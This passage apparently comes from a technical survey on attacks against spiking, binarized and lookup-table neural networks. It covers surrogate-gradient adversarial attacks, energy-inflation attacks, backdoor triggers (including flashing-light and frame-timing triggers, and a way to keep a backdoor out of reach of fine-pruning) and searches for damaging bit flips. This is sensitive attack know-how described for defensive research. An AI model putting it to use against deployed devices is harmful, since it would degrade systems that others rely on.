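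Most of this robustness came from the standard network. Converting a standard network that had no adversarial training gave a spiking network with a robust accuracy of 0.74%. Training the spiking network from scratch with the same adversarial objective gave 6.70%. Starting from the standard network's robust weights and fine-tuning only on clean images still gave 10.03%.

Conversion also makes it more practical to train against larger perturbations. Each adversarial example for a spiking network requires backpropagation through time, which takes a lot of computation, and Özdenizci and Legenstein found fine-tuning unstable with perturbations above 2/255. A standard network can train at 8/255 without difficulty. Converting such a network, with a stronger robustness term in the fine-tuning, raised the spiking network's robust accuracy to 26.90%. The standard network had 53.38% under a similar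 attack, so conversion lost about half of its robust accuracy.

### What several surrogates reveal

Özdenizci and Legenstein attacked each spiking network with an ensemble of 19 attacks, each using a different gradient rule. Sixteen used surrogate curves of different shapes and widths. The other three used the straight-through estimator, a gradient based on firing rates, and a rule that treats spiking neurons as ordinary activation functions in the backward pass. They counted a test image as robust only if none of the 19 attacks fooled the network.

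The table gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The standard networks were trained with plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART, a variant that puts more weight on misclassified examples.

| Dataset and original training | Standard network | Spiking, training surrogate only | Spiking, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 21.15% | 37.42% | 13.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 32.94% | 62.03% | 19.65% |
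| CIFAR-10, MART | 27.54% | 49.90% | 17.79% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 9.46% | 12.56% | 7.64% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 10.74% | 12.97% | 7.79% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 14.72% | 14.27% | 8.90% |

When the attack uses only the training surrogate, the TRADES network on CIFAR-10 appears almost twice as robust after conversion to a spiking network. The ensemble attack lowers the spiking network's accuracy by 42 percentage points, to well below the standard network's. The transfer results had already suggested gradient masking, because adversarial examples made on the standard network left the spiking network with 38.18% accuracy, compared with 62.03% under the white-box attack with the training surrogate.

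The ensemble works partly because it includes better surrogates and partly because different surrogates fool the network on different images. Under FGSM, the same network had 71.50% accuracy when the attack used the training surrogate, 46.68% when it used the best single surrogate and 41.42% when it used all of them. Attacks using the straight-through estimator barely worked, leaving the adversarially trained networks with about 90% accuracy.

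The standard networks also did better when each side faced only the strongest attack tested on it, so the gap isn't due solely to the spiking network facing 19 attacks and the standard network one. AutoAttack left the TRADES network on CIFAR-10 with 27.62% accuracy, while an ensemble version of APGD that tries each wrong class in turn left its spiking counterpart with 16.11%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 8.43% and 5.50%. The spiking results may be too high, because the ensemble uses fixed curves, and ASSG has produced stronger attacks than fixed curves on other adversarially trained networks.

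### Matched comparisons with fewer connections

In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues extended the conversion method to networks with most of their weights removed. They gave each weight of the standard network an importance score, adjusted the scores under adversarial training and kept the highest-scoring weights. The spiking network inherited the remaining connections and their values.

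The results cover several perturbation budgets. The attacks in the table use ten steps of PGD, with the surrogate ensemble for the spiking networks. All the networks were trained with adversarial examples at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| Dataset and connections | Network | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all | Standard | 93.1% | 82.2% | 63.9% | 25.2% |
| | Spiking | 92.0% | 74.9% | 59.8% | 27.9% |
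| CIFAR-10, 10% kept | Standard | 92.3% | 79.8% | 59.5% | 22.2% |
| | Spiking | 89.5% | 69.9% | 54.7% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100, all | Standard | 67.5% | 46.1% | 27.7% | 8.2% |
| | Spiking | 69.6% | 40.8% | 23.3% | 5.5% |
| TinyImageNet, all | Standard | 57.7% | 39.6% | 23.5% | – |
| | Spiking | 58.0% | 25.8% | 8.9% | – |

On TinyImageNet, where the spiking and standard networks are closest in clean accuracy, the standard network is far more robust. The spiking networks lead only on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, four times that used in training. For the network with 10% of its connections, the APGD attack narrowed that lead to 21.1% accuracy for the spiking version against 19.3% for the standard one. The spiking networks also had an extra round of adversarial training after conversion, so the lead may not come from the spikes.

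Removing connections had little effect on the spiking network's robustness until the pruning became extreme. With 70% of the connections removed, robust accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 27.9% for the full network. With 99% removed, the best pruning method still gave 85.2% clean and 22.9% robust accuracy. The values of the remaining weights mattered more than which connections remained. When Schmolli and colleagues trained a spiking network from scratch with the same 10% of connections left after pruning, its robust accuracy was only 9.7%, compared with 11.9% for randomly chosen connections.

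Schmolli and colleagues consider Square Attack a fairer test because it runs identically on both kinds of network. At 8/255, the spiking network with 10% of its connections was less accurate than the standard network after 500 queries (52.3% against 61.1%) but more accurate after 5,000 (36.3% against 32.7%). Özdenizci and Legenstein measured a much larger advantage for a full spiking network on CIFAR-10 (50.2% against 33.0%).

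But the same attack may not find both networks' errors equally well. The surrogate ensemble reduced the accuracy of that full spiking network to 13.18% at the same budget, so Square Attack missed adversarial examples for at least 37% of the test images. AutoAttack reduced the standard network's accuracy to 16.64%, so Square Attack missed them for about 16%. Random search apparently finds adversarial examples less reliably in spiking networks, perhaps because many small trial changes don't move any spikes. This can protect a device from an attacker with few queries, but it doesn't mean fewer adversarial examples exist.

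### Transfer between kinds of network

Adversarial examples often fail to transfer between spiking networks and other types, except to spiking networks converted from ordinary ones. This poor transfer can be mistaken for robustness.

Özdenizci and Legenstein's results suggest that transfer depends heavily on how the target learned its weights. They attacked each converted network with examples from two sources: the standard network it came from, and a spiking twin fine-tuned with a different random seed. These are the target's accuracies at 8/255:

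| Target network | Direct attack | From spiking twin | From standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original without adversarial training | 0.74% | 6.87% | 21.99% |
| CIFAR-10, original with adversarial training | 13.18% | 42.27% | 29.81% |
| CIFAR-100, original without adversarial training | 1.40% | 3.15% | 48.12% |
| CIFAR-100, original with adversarial training | 7.64% | 11.88% | 25.52% |

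The converted CIFAR-100 network without adversarial training looked fairly robust, at 48.12%, against attacks made with the standard network, but hardly robust at all against attacks made with the spiking twin. On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, the standard network was the better source of attacks. Özdenizci and Legenstein think this is because they fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 networks with a weaker robustness term, but they didn't test this.

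An attack on a spiking network or a vision transformer rarely produces images that fool both, but such images exist. It is therefore risky to defend by running the two networks side by side and rejecting inputs on which they disagree. The joint attack in *Attacking the Spike* finds images that fool both, and was up to 91.4% more effective against such combinations than conventional attacks such as APGD.

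### Retesting adversarial training

SNN-RAT, which Jianhao Ding and colleagues published in 2022, is a common benchmark for defences of spiking networks. It combines single-step adversarial training with a penalty that limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. The penalty pushes the weight matrices towards an amplification factor of 1, which leaves the size of the change the same. If each of ten layers had a factor of 1.5 instead, the change would grow 58-fold.

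SNN-RAT's original robust accuracy was 21.16% on CIFAR-10 and 11.31% on CIFAR-100, under seven steps of PGD at 8/255. Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced these figures by attacking the published networks with the surrogate gradient used in training. Their ensemble attack lowered robust accuracy to 13.47% and 7.76%. Under the ensemble version of targeted APGD, SNN-RAT kept 7.69% on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.11% for the network converted from TRADES. The two networks had similar clean accuracy, at 90.74% and 91.39% respectively.

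*Attacking the Spike* retested four other training methods using 40 steps of APGD at 0.031. One applies TRADES to a dataset enlarged with images generated by a diffusion model. Another, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD early so that the network learns from milder examples. The other two are HIRE, described earlier, and TIC, which adjusts the loss at every time step to control how the network spreads information over time. The success rates below are shares of the CIFAR-10 images that were classified correctly before the attack, and the last column is clean accuracy multiplied by the share that survived the strongest surrogate.

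| Training method | Clean accuracy | Success, weakest surrogate | Success, strongest surrogate | Approximate robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with generated images | 66.8% | 34.1% | 56.0% | 29% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 73.2% | 54.6% | 73.2% | 20% |
| HIRE | 89.0% | 31.3% | 98.5% | 1% |
| TIC | 92.3% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |

With only the weakest surrogate, HIRE's measured robust accuracy would have been about 61%. Both methods that kept substantial robustness were developed for standard networks, and they had much lower clean accuracy. The networks also differed in design, so the table isn't a precise ranking of the methods.

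### Keeping potentials away from the threshold

Some recent defences try to make spikes harder to change. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* introduces threshold-guarding optimization, or TGO, which penalizes neurons whose potentials come close to the threshold:

penalty = average of max(0, δ − |V(t) − V_th|)

Here V(t) is the potential, V_th is the threshold and δ is the desired distance between them. With δ = 0.3 and a threshold of 1, a potential of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.2 and a potential of 0.6 incurs none. The penalty's weight starts at zero and rises during training, because a large early penalty keeps the network from learning well. TGO reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

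Some neurons stay near the threshold anyway because they matter for classification, so TGO also adds random noise to the potentials. With a noise level of 0.2, raising a potential from 0.99 to 1.01 increases the probability of a spike from 48% to 52%, instead of switching the neuron from silent to firing.

The TGO researchers tested a WideResNet, a wider form of ResNet, with four time steps on CIFAR-10. They used a budget of 8/255:

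| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.32% | 14.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with TGO | 88.79% | 51.40% | 11.67% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | 91.32% | 39.14% | 21.15% | 12.93% |
| Adversarial with TGO | 88.16% | 63.03% | 42.52% | 20.11% |
| SNN-RAT | 91.44% | 42.02% | 23.90% | 14.18% |
| SNN-RAT with TGO | 87.33% | 69.16% | 54.59% | 33.13% |

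Without adversarial training, TGO's protection almost vanishes after 40 steps. Combined with SNN-RAT, TGO keeps much more accuracy than SNN-RAT alone, but accuracy still falls from 38.07% at 20 steps to 33.13% at 40.

### Harder to flip, or harder to differentiate

Moving potentials away from the threshold can protect a network, but it can also hide information from the attacker. A neuron 0.5 below its threshold needs ten times as large a change in potential to fire as one 0.05 below it, which is real protection. But the surrogate curve from the earlier examples also gives the farther neuron a slope of only 0.03, compared with 0.44 for the nearer one, so the attacker gets much less information about it.

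Surrogate gradients can shrink without the neurons becoming harder to flip. If training doubles the spread of potentials around the threshold, every potential lies twice as far from it, so the surrogate gradients shrink. But a change in the image also moves the potentials twice as far, so the neurons are no harder to flip. Large logits caused a similar problem for attackers of binarized networks.

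Part of the theory behind TGO doesn't separate these effects. According to that part, having fewer neurons near the threshold makes gradients smaller, which limits how much an attacker can change the output. But these gradients come from the surrogate, which doesn't affect the network's output. The theory's other argument, that neurons far from the threshold flip less easily, doesn't have this problem. The same question applies to MPD-SGR, a 2025 method by Runhao Jiang and colleagues, because it shapes the potentials so that fewer fall where the surrogate gradient is large.

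TGO's own results suggest that both effects may be present. On CIFAR-100, the researchers added the two parts of TGO separately to a VGG-11 trained with SNN-RAT:

| Addition to SNN-RAT | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Threshold penalty | 61.4% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Noise | 68.1% | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| Both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 9.3% |

The threshold penalty helped against FGSM but slightly reduced accuracy under 40-step PGD, as one would expect if it mainly made the gradient harder to follow. Nearly all of the improvement under PGD came from the noise, and testing that defence properly requires an attack that averages gradients over random noise samples.

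The researchers did average three gradients per step in a separate test with APGD, on a WideResNet for CIFAR-100. After seven steps, robust accuracy was 18.93% for adversarial training with TGO, 14.48% for a rival method that trains the network to have sparse gradients, and 9.34% for adversarial training alone. After 40 steps, TGO kept some advantage over adversarial training alone (7.53% compared with 3.62%) but almost none over the rival method (7.20%).

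TGO passes several of the usual checks for gradient masking. PGD beats FGSM, more steps lower accuracy, and an attack with random starts and several target classes gives results close to APGD's. However, the main experiments don't vary the surrogate, and varying it exposed much of the false robustness in SNN-RAT and HIRE. ASSG would be a particularly useful test because it widens the surrogate's curve for neurons far from the threshold, so the distance TGO creates would no longer cut off the attacker's gradient.

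## Attacks on the energy use and training data of spiking networks

An attacker can increase a spiking network's energy use by feeding it inputs that provoke extra spikes, even if every answer stays correct. An attacker can also alter the network's training data so that it later gives a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. Standard networks are vulnerable to both attacks, but event-based computation makes the first easier and allows new kinds of trigger for the second.

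### From spikes to energy

On an event-driven chip, a spike travels along each of a neuron's outgoing connections, and each delivery is one synaptic operation. The number of these connections is the neuron's fan-out. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, estimate the energy for one input as

energy = e · Σ (fan-out of neuron n × spikes from neuron n)

where e is the chip's energy per operation, 23.6 picojoules for Intel's Loihi 1.

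The earlier neuron keeps half its potential at each step and has a threshold of 1. With an input of 0.6 per step, it fires every third step, or four times in twelve steps. An input of 0.67 takes the potential to 1.005 at the second step, so the neuron fires six times in twelve steps. With a fan-out of 1,000, the two extra spikes raise the number of operations from 4,000 to 6,000 and the energy from 94 to 142 nanojoules. With a fan-out of 10, they would use about half a nanojoule.

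The attacker therefore looks for a change δ that solves

maximize S(x + δ), with δ inside the budget and the predicted class unchanged

where S is the number of spikes in the whole network. The true slope of S is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker again needs a surrogate gradient.

*Efficiency attacks on spiking neural networks* (Krithivasan, Sen and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of attack under the name SpikeAttack. It adds a small perturbation to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, which enter the network as random spikes. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, it multiplied the number of spikes by 1.7 to 2.5 and left the predicted class unchanged on more than about 95% of images. The extra spikes also slow the network. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) reports that the SpikeAttack team traced most of the delay to memory accesses, because the chip must fetch weights and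 membrane potentials when spikes arrive.

### Provoking spikes in event recordings

Raptis and Stratigopoulos adapted the attack to binary event grids. Their loss has three parts:

w₁ · Var(x₀ − x) + w₂ · Σ max(0, T − spikes of neuron n) + w₃ / (spikes for the original answer + 10⁻⁷)

Here x₀ is the original recording, x the altered one and T the number of time steps. The first part keeps the number of flips down, and the last rewards spikes from the output neuron for the original answer. Since no neuron can fire more than T times, minimizing the middle part is the same as maximizing the total spike count. The middle part weights all spikes equally, so an attacker could probably make the network waste more energy by weighting each spike by its neuron's fan-out.

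They also built a universal mask, which flips the same entries in every recording. They chose these entries in a single pass over ten training recordings per class, picking those whose flips should raise the spike count most on average. The table compares this mask with the attack that optimizes each recording separately. A simulated cochlea turned the spoken digits into spikes.

| Dataset and attack | Spikes | Synaptic operations | Same answer | Accuracy | Estimated energy per input |
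|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, separate | × 1.87 | × 1.50 | 99.5% | 98.2% → 97.7% | 3.40 → 5.06 mJ |
| Spoken digits, separate | × 1.80 | × 1.61 | 99.9% | 76.2% → 76.1% | 0.059 → 0.093 mJ |
| DVS-Gesture, separate | × 2.46 | × 2.60 | 98.5% | 86.7% → 85.2% | 8.98 → 22.22 mJ |
| N-MNIST, mask | × 1.39 | × 1.19 | 91% | 98.2% → 90.2% | 3.40 → 4.04 mJ |
| Spoken digits, mask | × 1.33 | × 1.24 | 73% | 76.2% → 65.8% | 0.059 → 0.073 mJ |
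| DVS-Gesture, mask | × 1.05 | × 1.09 | 89% | 86.7% → 81.1% | 8.98 → 9.79 mJ |

The separate attack more than doubles the energy use on DVS-Gesture and hardly changes the network's answers, but it isn't practical on a live stream. Finding the flips for one 1.45-second gesture recording took four minutes on an A100 graphics processor. The attack also flipped about 54,600 entries per recording, which is only 0.11% of the grid, but nearly all of the grid is empty to begin with.

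The mask takes almost no computation to apply, but it is much weaker. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report that it achieves 43% to 74% of the spike inflation of the separate attack, but they get this range by dividing one total by the other. If only the added spikes count, the shares are 45% on N-MNIST, 41% on spoken digits and 3% on DVS-Gesture. The mask also changes 9% to 27% of the answers, so a user might notice it. The paper doesn't compare the mask with a random one of the same size, which was necessary because almost any added events will cause some spikes.

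For a device that classifies one gesture per second, the mask's extra energy comes to about 7 watt-hours a year, an average of 0.8 milliwatts. This is an estimate from operation counts, not a measurement on a chip. It leaves out static power, which the attack doesn't raise, so the chip's total consumption would grow by less than the table suggests.

An attacker could install the mask by tampering with the sensor's driver. The paper also suggests placing a fixed light in the camera's view, but a steady light causes events only when it comes on. Light also cannot delete events, as the mask sometimes does.

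In a spiking network, the energy used by the main computation depends on the input. A standard image classifier, by contrast, performs about the same number of multiplications for every image unless its hardware skips zeros, so energy attacks on standard networks need some other part of the system whose workload depends on the input. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan, 2020) targeted zero-skipping hardware by reducing the number of zeros in the networks' signals. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, Phantom Sponges, an attack on object detectors, failed to increase the workload of the network itself with a universal pattern and instead slowed down the later filtering of its detections.

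### Planting a trigger during training

A backdoor attack adds altered examples to the training set. The attacker inserts the trigger into some recordings, relabels them with a target class and mixes them with clean ones. Training then minimizes

Σ L(f(x), y) over clean examples + Σ L(f(x̂), target) over altered examples

The trained network works normally unless an input contains the trigger, so testing it on clean data reveals little about the attack. In this section, the success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

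Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaky Spikes*, assume that a client pays an outside company to train the network and the company plants the backdoor. They divided each recording into 16 frames. At each pixel, a frame can show a brightening event, a darkening event, both or neither, so a trigger has only four "colours". They tested four designs:

- The static trigger is a square that stays in the same place in every frame.
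- The moving trigger is a square that shifts by two pixels per frame.
- The smart trigger moves within one of nine regions of the frame. The attacker chooses the region by its activity and the colour by how common it is there.
- The dynamic trigger is a faint pattern that a second spiking network, g, generates for each recording and frame.

The attacker trains the dynamic trigger's generator together with the classifier, whose loss is

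α · L(f(x), y) + (1 − α) · L(f(x + g(x)), target), with no entry of g(x) larger than γ

Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 10%. Squares covering 1% of the frame worked reliably only on N-MNIST, while squares covering 10% also worked on harder datasets. With well-chosen settings, the static and moving triggers gave these results (N-Caltech101 contains event recordings of pictures of objects):

| Dataset | Static: clean accuracy | Static: success | Moving: clean accuracy | Moving: success |
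|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.4% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 67.7% | 100% | 68.2% | 100% |
| DVS-Gesture | 92.0% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| N-Caltech101 | 76.5% | 99.4% | 76.2% | 98.5% |

The smart trigger worked best in the most active region with the rarest colour, but failed on DVS-Gesture, which has few recordings. The dynamic trigger succeeded every time on N-MNIST and at least 95% of the time on DVS-Gesture, unless α was as high as 0.9.

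Abad and colleagues also asked 25 people to pick the altered image out of four. On average, 51% found the static trigger, 73% the moving one and 84% the smart one. Only 4%, or one person, found the dynamic trigger at γ = 0.01. Guessing alone should have produced about six correct answers, so the exact figure means little. Such a faint pattern adds fractional values, which a binary event grid can't hold.

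Little of this depends on spikes. The static square copies BadNets, an early backdoor attack on standard image classifiers. *Flashy Backdoor* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Jin and colleagues in which backdoors survived the conversion of a standard network into a spiking one at a rate above 99%.

### Triggers for a real event camera

The square triggers are hard to reproduce in front of an event camera. Riaño and colleagues explain that each pixel of such a camera adapts to the new brightness after a change. A printed square would therefore cause a few events when it appeared and then vanish from the recording, but the static trigger has to be present in all 16 frames.

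They replaced it with a flashing light, which gives the pixels time to reset between flashes. In digital tests on DVS-Gesture with 10% of the training data poisoned, a full-frame flash succeeded 19% of the time when it lasted one frame and 99% when it lasted two. Smaller triggers needed more frames and gave erratic results. With a trigger covering 10% of the frame for six frames, success averaged 63% but varied widely over three runs.

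Timing also mattered. Six consecutive full-frame flashes at the end of a recording succeeded only 25% of the time. Riaño and colleagues suspect that a late trigger leaves the neurons too little time to build up potential. But five flashes at the end with a clean frame between them succeeded every time, so the number of flashes alone doesn't explain the low success rate.

For the physical test, the researchers trained a network only on digitally inserted flashes. They then filmed people making gestures while a red laser pointer or a household flashlight 20 cm from the sensor flashed at the camera. The flashlight's beam spread too much from further away, but the laser worked from different distances and positions. They report success rates of up to 100% with real light. The attacker needs no access to the camera's software, although anyone nearby could easily notice the flashlight.

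### Triggers made only of timing

Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, reorder existing frames and add nothing to the picture. Suppose a recording has frames 1 to 10:

| Trigger | Frames the network receives |
|---|---|
| Rate, half speed | 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 |
| Latency, one frame | 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 |
| Jitter, one swap | 6 2 3 4 5 1 7 8 9 10 |

With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was close to 100% on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101 in nearly all settings. In the main comparison, clean accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Different delays can also trigger different target classes. With five delays and five targets, the success rate averaged more than 99% on all three datasets, compared with 58% to 68% for five jitter patterns.

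Miah and colleagues argue that these triggers evade the spike-count checks that expose the square triggers. They report that jitter does not change their three count statistics at all. But swapping frames, like retiming spikes, usually changes the counts in individual time bins, so this result suggests that the comparison ignored the order of the frames. The rate and latency triggers have a simpler weakness in that they repeat whole frames. A real camera would rarely record identical consecutive frames that contain many events, so a defender could look for duplicates.

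Timing triggers need an input that unfolds over time, which standard networks also receive when they process video or audio. *BadSNN* (2026) plants a backdoor that is more specific to spiking networks by varying the settings of the spiking neurons during training. In tests by Miah and colleagues, the attack succeeded every time on N-MNIST but only 8% of the time on CIFAR10-DVS and less than 1% on N-Caltech101.

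### Defences borrowed from standard networks

Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) was the defence that spiking neurons disrupted most directly. It stimulates single neurons to find one that pushes the output strongly towards one class. This relies on the bends in ordinary activation functions, which spiking neurons lack. Abad and colleagues found that ABS flagged clean networks as compromised and identified the wrong target class for poisoned ones. ABS also assumes that a trigger looks the same in every input, so it can't detect the dynamic trigger.

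STRIP, another defence, mixes a suspicious input with clean ones. If the network's prediction hardly varies, a trigger is probably controlling it. Abad and colleagues found that predictions for event data varied very little even without a trigger, so the results for clean and poisoned recordings overlapped. Miah and colleagues detected static triggers almost perfectly with STRIP, but not timing triggers. A static trigger such as a square can survive mixing, whereas adding frames from a normally ordered recording probably hides a change in timing. The two teams may have got different results for static triggers because they adapted STRIP to event data differently.

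Other failures have less to do with spikes. The spectral signatures method searches the training data for outliers in the network's internal signals, removes them and retrains. It discarded some clean recordings, kept poisoned ones and left the attack's success rates almost unchanged. Fine-pruning removes neurons and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Abad and colleagues found that the pruning did little, while the retraining often weakened the backdoor. An attacker who expected this defence could poison less data or keep the backdoor out of the last convolutional layer, which is the layer that fine-pruning prunes. On DVS-Gesture, a backdoor kept out of that layer had a success rate of 79% before fine-pruning and 89% after it.

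Miah and colleagues found that retraining on clean data barely affected any backdoor on N-MNIST or CIFAR10-DVS. Their defender had only 500 clean recordings for N-MNIST and 100 for each of the other datasets, which may explain part of the difference. The timing triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time in 47 of the 63 combinations of trigger, dataset and repair method. In some of the other combinations, the repair worked only by making the network much less accurate on clean data. On CIFAR10-DVS, one pruning method cut the rate trigger's success to 3% but also cut clean accuracy to 29%.

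A detector designed for spiking networks was also unreliable. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that checks membrane potentials in the last spiking layer for signs that the network abnormally favours a class. Miah and colleagues tested this method on backdoors with square and timing triggers. It caught most of them on CIFAR10-DVS, three on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101, where they used the largest network.

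## Bit flips and faults in stored weights

A trained network is stored as numbers in memory, and changing a few of their bits can ruin it without altering its training data or input. Radiation, heat and low supply voltage sometimes flip bits by accident, and attackers can also flip them deliberately. The damage depends on which bit flips and what it represents, so the number format matters more directly here than in attacks through the input. A diffractive network's weights are built into its printed sheets, so the equivalent attack is to change an optical part.

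### One flip in three number formats

A 32-bit floating-point weight combines a sign s, an eight-bit exponent e and a fraction m between 1 and 2:

w = (−1)ˢ · m · 2^(e − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, m is 1 and e is 126. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by about 0.00000006. Flipping the top bit of the exponent adds 128 to e, which changes the weight to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Any sum that includes this weight is useless unless the matching input is zero.

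An 8-bit integer weight has no exponent. Its top bit counts as −128, so flipping it changes the weight by 128 steps. *Bit-by-Bit* (Kundu, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight that drops from +123 to −5. This error is large but can't exceed the range of the format.

Flipping a binary weight's only bit turns +1 into −1 or the reverse, which changes the weighted sum by 2 when the input is also ±1. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the sum can lie anywhere from −784 to 784, and the flip changes the neuron's output only if it moves the sum from 0 to −2 or from −2 to 0. If the products of weights and inputs were random, that would happen about 3% of the time.

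Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derived the expected squared error in a neuron's sum when every stored bit flips independently with a small probability p. Leaving out terms in p², it is

p · (4ᴮ − 1)/3 · Σ xᵢ² for B-bit integer weights

4p · Σ xᵢ² for binary weights

With B = 8 the first factor is 21,845, but this is in squared steps of the integer format, so its effect depends on the size of the weights. If a typical weight is 20 steps, the squared error is 55p times the square of that weight, compared with 4p for a binary weight. If a typical weight were 100 steps, the 8-bit figure would be only 2.2p, lower than the binary one. One-bit weights are therefore safer mainly because they have no unused range for a flip to reach. Trained 8-bit weights usually have unused range because most of them are small.

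### Random flips in arithmetic, binary and lookup-table networks

Bacellar and colleagues tested the formulas in simulation on two image datasets, spoken keyword recognition and the detection of machine faults from sound. They flipped bits at random, running about 100 trials at each error rate. The accuracy of small floating-point networks fell to chance once about one bit in 100,000 had flipped, while binarized networks stayed usable up to about one in 1,000.

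The size of the MNIST network helps explain why floating point fails at such a low error rate. The network takes up 795 kilobytes, or about 6.5 million bits. At an error rate of one in 100,000, about 65 bits flip, of which two on average are top exponent bits. In the same paper, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy at this rate, while one with 64 was hardly affected. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to errors adding up across a neuron's inputs. A simpler possible explanation is that the wide network has sixteen times as many weights, so it should have about eight flipped top exponent bits per trial, while the narrow one should average one every two trials.

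The activation function between layers also affects how well a network tolerates faults. The usual choice, ReLU, passes positive values through unchanged, so a huge error reaches the next layer in full. A sign or step function limits the same error to one wrong output. In the tests, networks with ReLU failed earliest and those with step functions lasted longest.

The most resilient networks in the comparison have no weights. Like the weightless networks described earlier, they are made of small lookup tables, but they have several layers, and training adjusts the table contents using an estimated gradient. For example, a two-input table that computes AND holds 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the third entry flips, the table is wrong for address 10 but still correct for the other three. In a six-input table, a flip affects one address in 64, whereas a flipped weight affects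 every input for which the signal it multiplies isn't zero.

At an error rate of 0.1%, the table networks lost almost no accuracy, while the 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point networks lost about 62 percentage points on average. The table networks lost about 2 points with 10% of bits flipped and about 8 points with 20% flipped. The accuracy of floating-point convolutional networks had collapsed by the time 1% of bits were flipped, and that of binarized ones collapsed at slightly higher rates.

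These comparisons use the same error rate for every network, which suits accidental faults. But an attacker can make only a limited number of flips, and the same rate means more flips in a larger network. On MNIST, a rate of one in 1,000 means about 6,500 flips in the floating-point network, 205 in the binarized one and 49 in the table network. The figure of one address in 64 is right only if all addresses are equally common. Most MNIST pixels are black, so some addresses probably come up for most images, and an attacker would target those entries.

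When every stored bit was flipped, table networks with an even number of layers recovered much of the accuracy they had lost at lower flip rates. Many trained tables hold opposite values at opposite addresses, as the table for a three-bit majority vote does. Flipping every entry in the first layer inverts its outputs, so the second layer looks up the opposite addresses, where such tables hold the opposite values. The second layer's entries are also flipped, so the two inversions cancel.

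### Searching for the worst bits

The effect of random bit flips is a poor guide to the effect of deliberate ones. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack that reduced an 8-bit ResNet-18 to guessing by flipping 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million. The search for these bits resembles a gradient attack on an input. It computes how the loss changes with each stored weight, estimates which flip would raise the loss most, makes that flip and repeats the process.

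A defence proposed by He and colleagues trains networks with binary weights. To push accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 11%, the bit-flip search needed 19.3 times as many flips on a defended ResNet-20 as on an undefended one, and 480.1 times as many on a defended VGG-11. Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021) extended the defence to activations and measured robustness by the number of flips needed to reduce a network to guessing.

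The number of bit flips a search finds is only an upper limit on the number an attack needs, because a better search might find a smaller set. Binary activations also make the gradient less reliable, so a search that follows it may use more flips than necessary.

Kundu and colleagues demonstrated a better search by attacking BinaryNet, the original binarized design, which has 10.3 million binary weights. Their search first finds the layers where flipping the weights with the largest gradients does the most harm, which were the first convolutional layer and the last fully connected one. It then selects about 1,000 weights with unusual gradients. An evolutionary algorithm flips random sets of these weights in the binarized network, keeps the most damaging sets and combines them into new ones. The gradients come from a real-valued stand-in for the network, but the algorithm compares sets using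 the binarized network's own loss.

The table gives accuracy after each attack, with the number of flips in brackets:

| Dataset | No attack | Random (50,000) | Earlier search | Search by Kundu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.07% | 91.9% | 45.2% (500) | 42.1% (200) |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 80.05% | 38.1% (740) | 39.5% (400) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.7% | 98.5% | 42.8% (950) | 31.48% (150) |

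On traffic signs, the new search did more damage with 84% fewer flips, so the earlier search had made the network look much more resistant than it was. The paper's headline figure of 68.1% is the relative drop in accuracy from 98.7% to 31.48%. With 400 flips, accuracy fell to 0.6% on traffic signs, but it was still about 33% on Fashion-MNIST and four times the level of guessing on CIFAR-10. Kundu and colleagues describe the aim as turning the network into a random output generator, which 400 flips achieved only on traffic signs.

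Binarization thus makes the attack harder without preventing it. Attacks with a narrower aim take less effort. *T-BFA* (2020) studied flips that send chosen images to a chosen class, and its attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time on a network with binary weights, using about five times as many flips as without binarization. In at least one case, a binarized network's small size protected it better than its number format did. The attack in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) plants a backdoor by flipping bits, and can make no more flips than the model has pages of memory. A binarized ResNet-32 fills only 65 pages, and 65 flips weren't enough. According to the paper, other kinds of fault don't have this limit.

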